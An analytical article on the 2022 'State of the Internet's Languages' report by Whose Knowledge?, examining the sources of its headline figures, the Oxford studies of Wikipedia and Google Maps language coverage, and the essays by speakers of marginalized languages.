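# The "State of the Internet's Languages" report (2022): methods, findings and reception

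## Who made the report, how, and what it claims

The *State of the Internet's Languages* is a report on how many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages people can use online, and how speakers of the others manage. Whose Knowledge?, a global campaign to bring the knowledge of marginalized communities onto the internet, launched it on 23 February 2022 with its research partners, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Centre for Internet and Society in India. The report is a website with three main parts: statistics about popular sites and apps, first-person accounts by speakers of many languages, and a summary with proposals for action. The launch came two days after International Mother Language Day, in the first weeks of UNESCO's International Decade of Indigenous Languages.

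### The organisers, their premise and their terms

Whose Knowledge? led the project and paid for the Oxford Internet Institute's part. The institute is a University of Oxford department that uses social science methods to study the internet. Two of its researchers, Martin Dittus and Mark Graham, analysed Wikipedia and Google Maps, and Dittus presented the survey of platforms at the launch, according to Whose Knowledge?'s *Does the internet speak your language?* (2022). The Centre for Internet and Society is a non-profit whose work includes digital accessibility, openness and internet governance. It collected proposals from would-be contributors, and its researcher P.P. Sneha circulated the invitation to submit them, according to Whose Knowledge?'s *Call for Contributions* (2019).

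All three organisations started from the idea that language is "a good proxy for, or way to understand, knowledge", as Whose Knowledge?'s *Language Justice* puts it. They argue that different languages carry different ways of knowing the world, and that most knowledge online exists only in colonial languages, above all English. In their view, a community that cannot write or search in its own language therefore cannot add what it knows or easily read what others have added, which deepens the inequalities it already faces offline.

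The premise is useful in practice because researchers can count languages but not knowledge, but it does not always hold. Bilingual people can publish their community's knowledge in English, and a language can have thousands of web pages that contain nothing its speakers need. At a planning meeting in 2019, some of the project's own allies asked whether a preoccupation with measurement and content was a good way to pursue justice for indigenous languages at all.

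"State of the Internet's Languages" defines a marginalized language as one that past or present "structures and processes of power and privilege", such as colonialism and capitalism, push aside, however many people speak it. One of the report's reviewers quotes this definition in an essay for the Mozilla Foundation. Zulu and Guaraní can qualify even though each has millions of speakers. A dominant language has wide institutional and digital support, either globally, like English, or within a region, like Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. The drawback of this approach is that classifying a language requires a historical judgement as well as population figures. Hindi and Bengali, which have huge numbers of speakers but patchy support online, are difficult to classify.

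Reading the statistics also requires distinguishing interface languages, which a site or app offers for its menus, buttons and settings, from content languages, in which the information on it is written. The two often differ. People post every day in languages that no app has ever offered for its menus, and an app can offer menus in a language but have hardly anything to read in it.

### From a call for essays to a website

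The organisers began looking for contributors in August 2019. In *Call for Contributions and Reflections*, Friedman (2019) forwarded the full text of their call to a mailing list for linguistic anthropologists. The organisers asked people how they and their communities used their language online, what they wished they could create or share, what content existed and what was missing, and which technologies got in the way. Contributors did not need to be academics. They could write an essay, make a video or a work of art, or sit for an interview, in any language, for an honorarium of 500 US dollars. The call went out in Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, English, isiZulu, Spanish and Tamil.

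The organisers also told applicants what they expected to find. They called the research a baseline "to demonstrate how far we are from making the internet multilingual", and asked for help telling the story of how limited the internet's language capacities were. This expectation matters little for a count of menu languages, which doesn't depend on what the counter hopes to find, but it matters more for the essays, because people who got by perfectly well online in their own language had less reason to apply.

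On 23 and 24 October 2019, just before Mozilla's annual festival, Whose Knowledge? brought thirty people to London. *Decolonizing the Internet's Languages* (Vrana, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes an invitation-only meeting of archivists, linguists, translators, programmers, Wikipedia editors and funders from more than 20 countries, about half of them from the Global South. Sneha and Dittus showed preliminary data on the first day. Much of the discussion was about things that are hard to count. Participants pointed out that most of the world's languages are oral and that the internet favours writing. They asked how to get from 300 Wikipedias, "only 100 really active", to 3,000.

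The Oxford work had begun the month before. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Decolonizing the Internet's Languages* lists its dates as September 2019 to August 2020 and describes its task as original research and visualisations about languages "currently underserved by the most popular online platforms". The organisers first promised to publish the report in early 2020, then in mid-2020. It appeared about a year and a half after the second date. Most of the analysis, interviewing and writing took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

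Whose Knowledge? says the finished site has contributions in 10 languages, from 22 language communities in 12 countries, and that nearly one hundred people worked on it. The Centre for Internet and Society gives 13 languages and over 100 people. The two organizations are probably counting languages differently, because Whose Knowledge? also mentions 13 languages when it thanks everyone who researched, created or reviewed content. The report's statistics cover 39 platforms, apps and devices. By the end of March 2022, readers could use the site in nine languages, including Swahili, Bangla and Zapotec, an indigenous language of Mexico. Taiwanese Mandarin and International Sign were to follow.

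### Where the figure of 500 languages comes from

When Whose Knowledge? announced the report, it said that roughly 500 of more than 7,000 spoken and signed languages are represented online "in any form of information or knowledge", and that 75% of those who access the internet do so in only ten languages.

The first figure, about 500 languages represented online, is older than the report's findings. Vrana and colleagues gave it as their estimate in early 2020, when the Oxford project was about halfway through, but didn't say how they reached it. By then the same number had been circulating for a decade.

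It goes back at least to the ITU's *Target 9* (2010), a chapter in a monitoring report by the UN's telecommunications agency. A chart there compares some 7,000 living languages with an "estimated number of localized languages", 500. The estimate is based on Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number so that computers can handle text. Unicode encodes scripts rather than languages, and a single script such as Latin can serve hundreds of languages. The agency estimated that the 140 scripts encoded by then covered the character sets of about 500 languages.

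The 500 were languages that a computer could in principle display, whether or not anybody had ever put a page online in them. The ITU was careful to distinguish display from actual use. It listed twelve requirements for a language to be fully represented online, including a written form, a keyboard, trained people, motivated users, searchable content and money.

That care got lost along the way. The Broadband Commission (2012), a UN body that promotes internet access, printed the 500 in a chart of its own with no definition beside it. The Broadband Commission (2015) printed it again, unchanged. Then a journalist, in Quartz's *The internet may have reached peak language*, explained localized languages as "those for which any webpages exist" and suggested that growth had stopped at 500. The plateau may be nothing more than one estimate printed twice. (The 2015 chart also gives about 8,000 as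 the number of living languages in 2012, from which Quartz inferred a steep fall to 7,100. The commission's own 2012 chart had said 6,000.)

The wording Whose Knowledge? uses, "represented online in any form", is close to the Quartz version and very different from the original. The evidence that the campaign took its number from this line of reports is circumstantial, because it consists of the same round figure being used for roughly the same idea after ten years in circulation.

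The headline figure is often given alongside Google's estimate that the world's 130 million or so published books were in about 480 languages. The Oxford Internet Institute and Whose Knowledge? both infer from this estimate that at most 7% of languages appear in published material (480 out of 7,000 is 6.9%), and an even smaller fraction online. The inference about online languages is shaky, because a language with no printed books can still be online in videos and voice messages. It also conflicts with the headline figure. In one paragraph, Vrana and colleagues say that about 500 languages are represented online, that about 480 are in print, and that a smaller share appear in digital content than in print. These claims cannot all be true unless "digital content" means something narrower than being "represented online", and Vrana and colleagues define neither term.

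It seems very unlikely that the project measured the figure of 500 itself. The Oxford researchers studied popular platforms, and none of those platforms comes near that number. Wikipedia, one of the broadest, has about 300 language editions. In a passage that the user jboy copied to a link-sharing site in *State of the Internet's Languages*, the organisers write that they found very little data and explored "only" a few areas with useful public information. The 500 is best read as a rough estimate that the organisers had before the research, and the platform counts as its findings.

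### What "represented in any form" could mean

The number depends almost entirely on where one sets the bar. Figures from 2010 and 2015 already differ by a factor of nearly ten.

| What a language needs in order to count | Languages | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Characters covered by encoded scripts | about 500 | ITU, 2010 |
| Support in Google Search | 348 | Broadband Commission, 2015 |
| A presence on the internet, in UNESCO research | more than 300 | Broadband Commission, 2015 |
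| A Wikipedia edition | 290 | Broadband Commission, 2015 |
| A Wikipedia edition with over 100,000 articles | 52 | Broadband Commission, 2015 |

Even these figures are less reliable than they look. The Google figure includes joke languages such as Klingon and Pirate. In its 2015 text, the commission estimated that 5% of the world's languages were online, which is about 355, but its chart showed 500, or 7%. It admitted that there was no single reliable, standard way to measure linguistic diversity online.

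The standard for counting a language could also be lower than any in the table. If one recording in a sound archive is enough, the true number could well be above 500, but it would be a poor measure of whether people can do anything online in those languages. Private use is also hard to count. People at the London meeting asked whether extensive use of a local language on Facebook or YouTube counts when it happens outside the open web. A count of public pages would miss much of it.

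A count of encoded character sets suits signed languages worst of all, because it can only include languages that people write. Whose Knowledge? includes signed languages in its 7,000, and its main argument is that the internet should be multimodal, with speech, sign and image alongside text. If the 500 does come from the ITU's estimate, the campaign's best-known number reflects the same bias towards writing that the campaign objects to.

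### Ten languages, three quarters of users

The second figure is easier to trace. In their 2019 call, the organisers cited a 2015 UNESCO report in which ten languages accounted for 84.3% of internet users. The 75% in the 2022 report looks like a rounding of the 76.9% given for the top ten languages in a newer table, Internet World Stats' *Internet World Users by Language* (2020). Vrana and colleagues had already linked to that website's statistics in 2020. If this is the source, the project took this figure from another source too. The top ten's share had been falling, from 82% in 2011 according to a chart that the Broadband Commission took from the same website.

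The table measures something a little different from what the headline claims. Internet World Stats combines population estimates with data on internet use, and assigns exactly one language to each person so that the totals add up to the world's population. Someone who speaks Kikuyu at home, Swahili in town and English at work is counted under only one language. The table counts 1.53 billion people under English, about twice the number of first- and second-language speakers in an older estimate mentioned on the same website, so the figure probably includes a great many people whose mother tongue is something else. Funredes, which runs an observatory of languages on the internet, warns that ignoring multilingualism can lead to "errors of huge proportion".

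The table therefore shows which language a statistician assigned to people who are online. It doesn't show which languages they use there, so the data don't support the claim that they "do so in only ten languages". This error may work against the report's purposes, because speakers of marginalized languages who also know English or French may be counted only under those larger languages, making internet users look less linguistically diverse than they are.

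The 75% figure can be compared with the same ten languages' share of the whole world population, online or not, which is 68% in the same table. Most of the concentration comes from how the website divides the world's population among languages, and differences in internet access add about nine percentage points. The gap in access is still large, since 67% of the people assigned to the top ten languages were online in 2020, against 42% of everyone else.

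## What the platform, Wikipedia and map data show

The project's own numbers are narrower in scope than the headline figures and easier to check. The researchers counted the menu languages of popular sites and apps, compared the language editions of Wikipedia, and searched Google Maps in many languages. Graham and Dittus (2022) describe the Wikipedia and map research at book length in *Geographies of Digital Exclusion*. The book's main findings match the campaign's account of the report, so it is the best guide to how the report's figures were produced.

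### Menus on 39 sites and apps

The platform survey covered the interface languages of 11 websites, 12 Android apps and 16 iOS apps. It found that support is concentrated in European languages with a colonial history, such as English, Spanish and Portuguese, and in regionally dominant languages such as Arabic and Mandarin Chinese. Wikipedia, Google Search and Facebook supported the most languages, with more than 100 each, according to Whose Knowledge?. A hundred languages is about 1.4% of the world's 7,000.

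The websites and apps add up to the report's total of 39, but they probably represent fewer services. Facebook, for example, has a website, an Android app and an iOS app. If every website and Android app in the survey also had an iOS version in it, there would be only 16 services. Whose Knowledge? gives the totals without the names, so the number could be anywhere from 16 to 39. Counting each version separately is reasonable, because a company may translate its website but not its app. But an average over all 39 would give some companies three times the weight of others.

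The Mozilla Foundation essay quotes several of the survey's results from the report. Among the ten most widely spoken languages, Hindi and Bengali often have less support than the rest, although about a billion people speak one or the other. Support also differs between eastern European languages and other European languages.

The most striking result is that over nine in ten Africans have to fall back on a second language to use "the platform", according to a sentence quoted in the essay. The singular suggests that the sentence comes from a passage about one service, but the quotation doesn't include its name. Whose Knowledge? makes the same claim about "digital platforms" in general. Whether the figure covers one service or many matters because Wikipedia, with its 300 languages, could serve Africans far better than an app with 30.

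The 90% figure is also puzzling because Egypt, Algeria, Morocco and Sudan have roughly a sixth of Africa's population, and most people there grow up speaking some form of Arabic. A platform with Arabic menus should therefore serve more than 10% of Africans in their first language. The claim could still be true of a platform without Arabic, or if the researchers treated Modern Standard Arabic, the written form that menus use, as a second language for people who speak Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic at home. That would be defensible, but then many of the 90% can read the menus without difficulty. The figure is decent evidence that few African languages appear in menus, but it isn't a reliable measurement of popular platforms as a group.

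### The size of Wikipedia's editions

Wikipedia's many language editions make it a good place to compare how much there is to read in each language. Graham and Dittus downloaded the editing history of all 298 editions that existed in May 2018. Whose Knowledge? gives no date for the report's Wikipedia data, but it lists the same five underserved languages as their book, in the same order. The report very likely uses the same download, which would make its data nearly four years old at the launch.

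The researchers compared the number of Wikipedia articles in each of the ten most widely spoken languages with its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. English, French, Spanish, Russian and Portuguese had roughly as many articles as their numbers of speakers would suggest, while Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian had far fewer. The French, Spanish and Portuguese editions were each larger than the Chinese, Hindi or Arabic one. Chinese internet users mostly rely on a separate set of platforms, which Graham and Dittus warn their work barely covers.

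Wikipedia has grown since then. By late 2025 it had articles in 342 languages, according to the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. Pew's *Wikipedia at 25* reports a total of over 66 million articles in December 2025, around 7 million of them in English. The other 341 languages average about 170,000 articles each, about a fortieth of the number in English.

Even that average overstates the size of a typical edition, because a few large editions pull it up. The Dutch edition had 2.2 million articles at the start of 2025. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest edition because of Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson that generates articles in Cebuano and Swedish. A few automatically generated sentences about a lake count as one article, just as a long history of a war does. For editions like Cebuano, the number of articles is therefore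 a very poor measure of how much people can learn from them or how many people are writing them.

### Which places Wikipedia covers, and in which languages

To see which parts of the world Wikipedia describes, Graham and Dittus counted geotags, the coordinates that editors attach to articles about places. They found more than seven million distinct locations across all editions. In 2010 there were 20 times as many geotagged articles about Europe as about Africa. By 2017 there were still four times as many, although Africa has more land and more people. The gap for Africa alone may be wider, because the book's regional charts group Africa with the Middle East. South Asia has a tenth as many articles as Europe, despite having about twice the population.

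Geotags are an imperfect measure. A single point represents a whole country, and a river usually gets the coordinates of its mouth. One edition may also split a topic into several articles while another covers it in a single section. The authors doubt that these problems distort the overall pattern. They also caution that no region has a correct number of articles, so population and land area are only rough benchmarks.

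The researchers tested the report's concern more directly by checking whether people can read about their own country in their own language. For each of 169 countries, they used estimates from the Unicode organisation to identify the local language that the most people can read and write. They then checked which Wikipedia language edition has the most articles about places in that country.

English is the most widely read local language in 34 of the countries, but it has the most Wikipedia articles about 98 of them. So for at least 64 countries, Wikipedia has more articles about local places in English than in the most widely read local language. Arabic is the most widely read language in 18 countries but has the most articles about only two, while Catalan has the most about four. About 40% of people in India can read Hindi and about 20% can read English, yet Wikipedia had 39,000 articles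 about Indian places in English and 11,000 in Hindi.

This test considers only which language comes first, so a useful local edition can fail because the English edition is so large and covers so much of the world. The test is more lenient about which languages count as local, since the researchers include any official language and any language that at least 30% of the population uses. Where English or French is official, a country can pass without a single article in any of its indigenous languages.

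About 90% of people in Madagascar are literate in Malagasy, but the researchers found fewer than a dozen Malagasy Wikipedia articles about places in the country, compared with 1,500 in English. The Malagasy count may be so low partly because it excludes articles without geotags.

Dittus and Graham (2019) found exceptions to this pattern in an earlier article on the same question, *Mapping Wikipedia’s Geolinguistic Contours*. They identified regions where Armenian, Catalan or Malay is a dominant source of information about local places.

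The book separately measures how much of the writing about a place comes from local people, since people elsewhere may also write about it in a local language. Wikipedia records the internet address of anyone who edits without an account, which gives a rough location. On average, under 15% of the edits to articles about an African country came from inside that country. The share was 35% for South Africa, 20% for Kenya and 85% for the United States. These figures leave out editors with accounts, whose locations are not public and who may behave differently.

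### How the researchers searched Google Maps

Anyone can download Wikipedia, but Google does not release its database of places, so Graham and Dittus could only study Google's data by running a very large number of searches and recording the results.

They began with a list of 44 English search terms. Most were things people look for in a city, such as a restaurant, a school or a pharmacy. The rest were general words such as "love", "tax" and "monkey", which they included to catch places that the ordinary terms missed, though few of these turned up much. (Elsewhere in the book the number is 45. The printed list has 45 entries, but the researchers dropped "hotel" after repeated errors, and "music" appears twice.)

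Professional and volunteer translators then put the terms into 23 languages. They chose words that a native speaker would type into a map, and the researchers kept every alternative they offered. The final list had about 1,350 terms.

The researchers laid a grid of search points over each of eleven cities: Berlin, Brussels, Dar es Salaam, Hong Kong, Kolkata, London, Montréal, Nairobi, New York, São Paulo and Tel Aviv. The points were 460 metres apart in most cities but 1.2 kilometres apart in Montréal, Nairobi and São Paulo, so the totals are better for comparing languages within one city than for comparing cities. A separate worldwide grid had 2,616 points on land, about 160 kilometres apart.

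The searches started in November 2019 and took about two months. At each point, a program entered the terms in the chosen languages, set Google to display everything in the language of the search, and saved up to 400 results. It ran 2 million searches in the cities and about 1.5 million on the worldwide grid, where it used only the ten most widely spoken languages.

Google gives every place a unique code, so the researchers could count the different places found by searches in each language, a measure they call content density. Google also labels each result with the language of its text, which let them check how many first-page results were in the language of the search.

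### Kolkata in three languages

Kolkata shows why both checks are necessary. English searches found 73,000 places, Hindi searches 63,000 and searches in Bengali, the main local language, 51,000. On these numbers, the map looks reasonably fair, since Bengali searches found 70% as many places as English ones.

But almost 40% of the results for Bengali searches and 50% of those for Hindi searches were in English, because Google had filled the gaps with English listings. The corrected results are shown as a map, without totals, but the totals can be estimated. Removing 40% of the Bengali places and half of the Hindi ones leaves a little over 30,000 for each language, less than half the English number. Hindi's lead over Bengali disappears, because it came from the extra English listings. The estimate is rough because the percentages describe first-page results, where the same popular places appear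 repeatedly. The corrected map also shows English ahead, as the leading language at 99% of the search points in the city.

An English listing is much better than a blank map for Bengali speakers who also read English, but a good part of the city is missing for people who read only Bengali. Some of the imbalance comes from the languages that businesses use, because a shop that advertises only in English is likely to have an English listing whatever Google does.

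The same two measures give very different impressions of the other cities.

| City | Search language | Places found | Places found in the best-covered language | Results in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkata | Bengali | 51,000 | 73,000 (English) | almost 40% English |
| Kolkata | Hindi | 63,000 | 73,000 (English) | 50% English |
| Dar es Salaam | Swahili | 1,100 | 5,300 (English) | 70% English |
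| Nairobi | Swahili | 4,300 | 30,000 (English) | 90% English |
| Tel Aviv | Arabic | 14,000 | 30,000 (Hebrew) | almost 60% Hebrew, 12% English |
| New York | Spanish | 73,000 | 85,000 (English) | over 90% English |

Nearly all the results for Spanish searches in New York are in English, although the city at first appears almost bilingual. Swahili does poorly on both measures, even though it is an official language in Tanzania and Kenya. Whose Knowledge? mentions only Kolkata, Dar es Salaam and Nairobi in its account of the report's local findings, so the comparison with richer cities comes from the book.

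### The world map

The worldwide searches found about three million places. English searches found around half of them. French, Spanish, Russian and Portuguese searches each found about a quarter, and Indonesian, Arabic and Mandarin searches about a tenth. Hindi searches found less than 5%, and Bengali searches less than 1%.

These percentages understate how well the map serves speakers of regional languages in daily use. Most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh and eastern India and rarely need Bengali maps of distant countries such as Peru. Graham and Dittus accept that nobody can expect Google to translate every place into every language. Still, Bengali speakers who travel soon find little on the map in their language. In London, Bengali searches found 120 places, while English searches found 100,000.

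This is partly because Google doesn't fill gaps equally for all languages. When it has no results in Arabic, French or Indonesian, it often shows English ones, but for Bengali and Hindi searches outside South Asia, it tends to show none. Bengali searches worldwide therefore return relatively little English, which could be mistaken for good coverage if one looked only at the language of the results.

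The authors acknowledge several limits to their method. Google doesn't publish what people type into its map, so they had to guess at realistic searches. The list of terms began in English, and the Chinese translators pointed out that their languages have more specific words for food and restaurants than "lunch" or "dinner". Google adjusts results to the individual, but the program searched without any user history, though the results broadly matched when the authors repeated some searches by hand from a personal account. The program also ran on a single computer in Britain, which Google may have taken into account.

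### Menus in Zulu, places in English

The researchers had also wanted to study cities where people speak Zulu, Xhosa and Guaraní, but early test searches showed that Google Maps had essentially no content in these languages. It presented South African cities in English and Afrikaans, and Paraguayan ones in Spanish. The report also includes this finding. Graham and Dittus put Zulu at 28 million speakers and Xhosa at 19 million, both including second-language speakers, and Guaraní at 6 million.

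Yet Google had announced a Zulu interface for Maps in 2018, the year before the main searches began. The authors are right to call Zulu "unsupported" when it comes to places, where its coverage was close to zero, but not when it comes to menus.

Google Maps has Swahili menus, but when the researchers searched for a restaurant in Dar es Salaam or Nairobi using the Swahili words *mkahawa* and *mgahawa*, they got no results. The English word "restaurant" brought up plenty of places, which Google labelled *mkahawa*. Google evidently had the places and the Swahili word for them, but its search didn't connect the two. This is a failure of search as much as a shortage of content, and fixing it ought to be easier than translating millions of listings.

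The distinction also matters in India. Google says in *L10n* that Maps users can choose one of nine Indian languages and search for places in the language they prefer. The Kolkata results suggest that they can search in Hindi, but that about half of what they find will be in English.

The evidence that Guaraní is absent is weaker than the evidence for the two South African languages, because the researchers never found enough translators to complete the list of terms. The findings for all three languages are also uncertain because Google's own software assigns the language labels. If that software doesn't recognise Zulu, it could label a Zulu listing as another language.

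The missing languages also limit how far the city results apply. The authors could only measure languages that already had some presence on the map, so they describe their work as "a study of the privileged few". The gap between Bengali and English in Kolkata is a gap between two relatively well-supported languages. For most of the world's 7,000 languages, the map would have had no content to measure.

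## What speakers of marginalized languages report

The report relies on its stories to show how a missing language affects people who need it, because its counts of menus, articles and map listings show only where the language is missing. The stories are essays, interviews and small studies by people who speak the languages or work closely with those who do.

### Nine proposals out of fifty

The call for contributions drew 50 submissions in over 38 languages, and the organisers chose nine, according to the Centre for Internet and Society. The organisers' only explanation was that every applicant had raised something different and that choosing was extremely difficult. The nine submissions cover languages ranging from Indonesian and Bengali, which have hundreds of millions of speakers, to Chindali, which Malanga proposed to study in one Malawian village.

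Because the contributors were chosen for variety, their essays reveal different kinds of obstacle but can't reliably show how many people meet each one. It is also hard to tell which way the selection biases the results. The call favoured people with problems to report, but the contributors are also unusually well equipped. Ishan Chakraborty, in *Disability, Society and Identity*, introduces himself as an assistant professor of English, and GISWatch's profile describes Donald Flywell Malanga as a university librarian with a master's degree. Both can switch to English when they find nothing in their own language. People who can't are probably worse off and much less likely to have written an essay for the report.

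The 2019 descriptions are only plans. Two later accounts help establish what the organisers published: the launch announcement by Whose Knowledge?, and Sneha's *Creating Multilingual Digital Infrastructures* (2022), which quotes the report's list of the languages in it.

| Contributor | Languages | Plan in 2019 | Evidence of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddie Brain, Joel Liddle, Leigh Harris and Graham Wilfred | Arrernte | How a community made its own emojis | Launch announcement |
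| Claudia Soria | Basque, Breton, Karelian, Sardinian | Surveys and tools from a European project | A reviewer quotes the essay |
| Donald Flywell Malanga | Chindali | Two panel discussions in a village | Launch announcement |
| Emna Mizouni | Arabic and African languages | Interviews with people who post and read online | List includes North African forms of Arabic |
| Ishan Chakraborty | Bengali | Experiences of people who are both queer and disabled | Launch announcement |
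| Joaquín Yescas Martínez | Mixe, Zapotec | Free software in his community | List includes Zapotec but not Mixe |
| Kelly Foster | Caribbean languages | Indigenous names in a public database | None in either account |
| Paska Darmawan | Indonesian | A survey of LGBTQIA+ content | Launch announcement |
| Uda Deshpriya | Sinhala, Tamil | The lack of feminist content | List includes Sinhala |

Seven of the nine therefore appeared, or very probably did. The contributions by Yescas Martínez and Foster are doubtful. The Zapotec entry could come from Ana Alonso, who was not among the original nine but spoke about Zapotec in the launch session on the stories. (Sneha's quotation leaves out a few words of the list, so a missing language proves little.)

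The list also includes three languages that nobody had proposed in 2019: Cree and Ojibway, from North America, and Mapuzugun, the language of the Mapuche in Chile and Argentina. The Cree and Ojibway story is probably the one about Twitter hashtags that Whose Knowledge? mentions without naming its author. The Mapuzugun story may involve Aldo Berríos, co-founder of Kimeltuwe, a project that teaches the language online to hundreds of thousands of followers. He later wrote an article with Alonso and Claudia Pozo of Whose Knowledge? for APC, a network of digital rights organisations.

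### Languages that are hard to write online

Ana Alonso is a linguist from a Zapotec community in Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. She was interviewed at the 2019 London meeting, and Whose Knowledge? published the interview as *Ana Alonso and the shifting attitudes towards Zapotec Indigenous languages* (2023). She said that when she searches for her community, she finds material about its culture, mostly in English, but no texts in Zapotec and no recordings of its varieties.

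Zapotec once had a pictorial script, but that tradition ended, and people who write the language today have no agreed way to spell its sounds. This makes both writing and searching harder. If two people spell a word differently, a search for one spelling may miss the other person's page. Spellcheckers and predictive keyboards are also harder to build, because their makers have to decide which spelling is correct.

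Alonso thinks attitudes are a bigger obstacle than spelling. She says Zapotec speakers keep hearing that their languages have no grammar and cannot be written, and have stopped passing the languages on to their children. A new keyboard would do little to change this. Whose Knowledge?'s summary of the interview puts the number of speakers at nearly half a million, so the problem is not simply that too few people speak Zapotec.

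People do use Zapotec online. Those who have moved to Los Angeles or other parts of Mexico use live video on Facebook like a radio station to keep in touch with home, and sometimes speak Zapotec on it. Alonso's group makes videos and captioned pictures, and translates children's stories on a platform called StoryWeaver. It grew from three people to seven in three years, which she takes as a sign that attitudes are changing, though such a small group is weak evidence. Zapotec has no standard spelling, but people still write longer texts in it, such as the translation of the report. Rising Voices' *RV newsletter connecting through diversity for inclusion* (2022) lists the variety used in that translation as Dill Wlhall.

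In their APC article, Pozo, Alonso and Berríos say that only about 4,000 of the world's languages have a writing system. The remaining 3,000 or so would need one before anyone could translate even a menu into them. A script is also of little use online until computers can handle it. Sneha and Sengupta, in *The many languages of digital infrastructures*, give the example of Santali, which has about 7.6 million speakers in South Asia. It gained its own script, Ol Chiki, in 1925, but Unicode didn't include the script until 2008.

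Sinhala and Tamil have had scripts for centuries, but Deshpriya's proposal still lists keyboards and input methods as significant barriers in both. OpenGlobalRights' *A language of no importance* traces such problems to the technology's original designers, who mostly wrote from left to right in the Roman alphabet.

Deshpriya wrote mainly about the shortage of feminist material in Sinhala and Tamil. According to the proposal, human rights discussions in Sri Lanka take place in English, which leaves out most of the population. It also says that lower courts work in Sinhala and Tamil, yet statutes, past judgments and even the constitution are unavailable in those languages. This can't be literally true, because the constitution requires the state to publish laws in both. The claim makes more sense if it describes what people can find online, in which case a woman who brings a case in Sinhala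 may have to look up the law in English.

### Content that is missing or hostile

Indonesian has few of these difficulties. It uses the Latin alphabet and has a standard spelling, and Global Voices' *From Mexico to Australia, Indigenous youth reimagine the internet for their languages* (2021) ranks it sixth among the ten languages that dominate the internet. Unlike Hindi and Bengali, it did not stand out for weak support in the platform survey, so its speakers probably get menus they can read.

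Paska Darmawan, a first-generation college student, did not understand English when they began looking for information about LGBTQIA+ people. They found many pages in Indonesian that presented such people in biased and harmful ways. Darmawan told the launch audience that they had to turn to English to find answers that affirmed their identity. For people who can't read English, Darmawan said, "I can only imagine how devastating it must be" to search and find nothing.

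The technology worked in this case, since Darmawan could search in Indonesian and get results in Indonesian. A survey of interface languages would record this as a success, and so would a count of pages, because it would include hostile pages as well as helpful ones. This case is the strongest reason in the report to read the stories alongside the numbers.

It is less clear that language is to blame. Inside Indonesia describes the news media as largely uncritical, and reports that Ma'ruf Amin, later the country's vice president, called in 2016 for laws to criminalise LGBT people. Context's *Indonesia may ban LGBTQ+ content online. What would the impact be?* describes a bill, first introduced in 2024, that would extend broadcasting restrictions on LGBTQ+ "behaviour" to social media and streaming. People who write supportive material in Indonesian therefore have more to worry about than a shortage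 of readers or tools. Translating English pages would ease the shortage of material but would not reduce the hostility. Language does determine who can get around the problem, since Indonesians who read English can look elsewhere.

Darmawan had also planned to map the existing LGBTQIA+ content in Indonesian across Wikipedia, websites and social media. Other people could check such a map, unlike a memory of old search results. Whose Knowledge? describes only the personal experience, so the finished essay may have left out the mapping.

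Chakraborty, who is queer and deafblind, published an essay in Bengali and English about a similar shortage in Bengali. In his proposal, he wrote that academic work in Bengali is scarce online, and scarcer still on people who are marginalized in more than one way. He also raised the question of format. Blind readers often use a screen reader, a program that speaks text aloud, but it cannot read a scanned page until software has recognised the letters. Feminism in India's *Beyond The Ramp* reports that most digital books in Bengali have not been processed this way, so disabled scholars can hardly even copy out a quotation.

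Writing in Bengali is no easier. Bengali voice input can produce complete nonsense, according to the same article, and one interviewee avoids long posts on social and political issues because typing in Bengali takes so much effort. So the people who find it hardest to write in Bengali include those best placed to fill the gap in Bengali material on disability.

An essay can explain this without showing how many people it affects. Whose Knowledge? later funded a project that tried to count them. Varta's *How language barriers create a privileged hierarchy for India's disabled* (2026) describes the project, which studies language and visual impairment in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. In West Bengal, 56% of visually impaired respondents said they could not use the internet in Bengali alone, according to The Wire's *Accessible Futures, Unequal Present*. In Bangladesh, only 6% could access content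 fully in Bengali.

Up to 44% of the respondents in West Bengal could apparently manage in Bengali alone, about seven times the share in Bangladesh, which is also Bengali-speaking. The difference may arise because the surveys asked different questions or reached different kinds of people. Better Bengali software would solve only part of the problem. In Whose Knowledge?'s *Bridging the Digital Divide by Building Accessible and Multilingual Tech*, Chakraborty and others point to the cost of assistive technology and to how few people know what is available.

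### Tools that companies build without speakers

Claudia Soria's essay, *Decolonizing Minority Language Technology*, draws on her own experience and on her Digital Language Diversity Project. The project, which the European Commission funded, surveyed how people use Basque, Breton, Karelian and Sardinian online. It also produced a six-level scale for rating how well a language is doing in digital settings, according to *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025).

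In a passage that the Mozilla Foundation essay quotes, Soria writes that one should ask whether there is a keyboard with the right characters for a language before asking whether a voice assistant works in it. She also objects that big companies design tools "with little or no involvement of speakers' communities" and assume that people who have so little will welcome anything.

Any Swahili speaker who tested Google Maps would have noticed the failed restaurant searches in Dar es Salaam. Still, a poor tool can be more useful than none, and a small community may not have anyone who can build a translation system. Soria's project offers communities a method called digital language planning, which is meant to help them decide what to work on. Their progress will depend on how many speakers and how much institutional support they already have. Basque has official status in part of Spain, with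 schools and a public broadcaster that use it, while Karelian has few speakers and far less institutional support.

### Why people post in another language

Malanga and Mizouni both set out to collect other people's testimony. Malanga planned two panel discussions in Chisitu, a village in the Misuku Hills of Malawi, with elderly people and ten young people from the Ndali community. He wanted to know how they could use Chindali online and what prevented them. Panels like these can reach people who rarely go online and so don't appear in platform data. But they are very small, and young people may hold back in front of their elders or a visiting librarian. Whose Knowledge? says the finished essay deals with political, social and cultural difficulties, which a list of supported languages would not show.

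In her proposal, Mizouni planned to ask African and Arab content creators why they use colonial languages online, and she mentioned poor connections, a lack of devices, and social or cultural barriers. The published piece may be narrower, because the report's list includes only forms of Arabic across North Africa, and Sneha and Sengupta refer to French and Arabic in Tunisia.

Her question matters for interpreting the counts of content. One Tunisian may write in French to reach readers in Paris. Another may do so only because Tunisian Arabic has no settled spelling and is harder to write. Both add a French page to the total, so a researcher would have to ask them to find out why each chose French.

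### Communities that make their own material

Several contributions describe people who have stopped waiting for companies to support their languages. The hashtag story resembles the research in *Digital Language Kinscapes*, in which Caranto Morford, McCormick and Ansloos studied Indigenous languages of Canada on Twitter. Indigenous users post a word of the day and gather around hashtags for particular nations, so learners meet the language in conversation. This requires no new software or menus in Cree or Ojibway, but it depends on a company that can change its service at any time.

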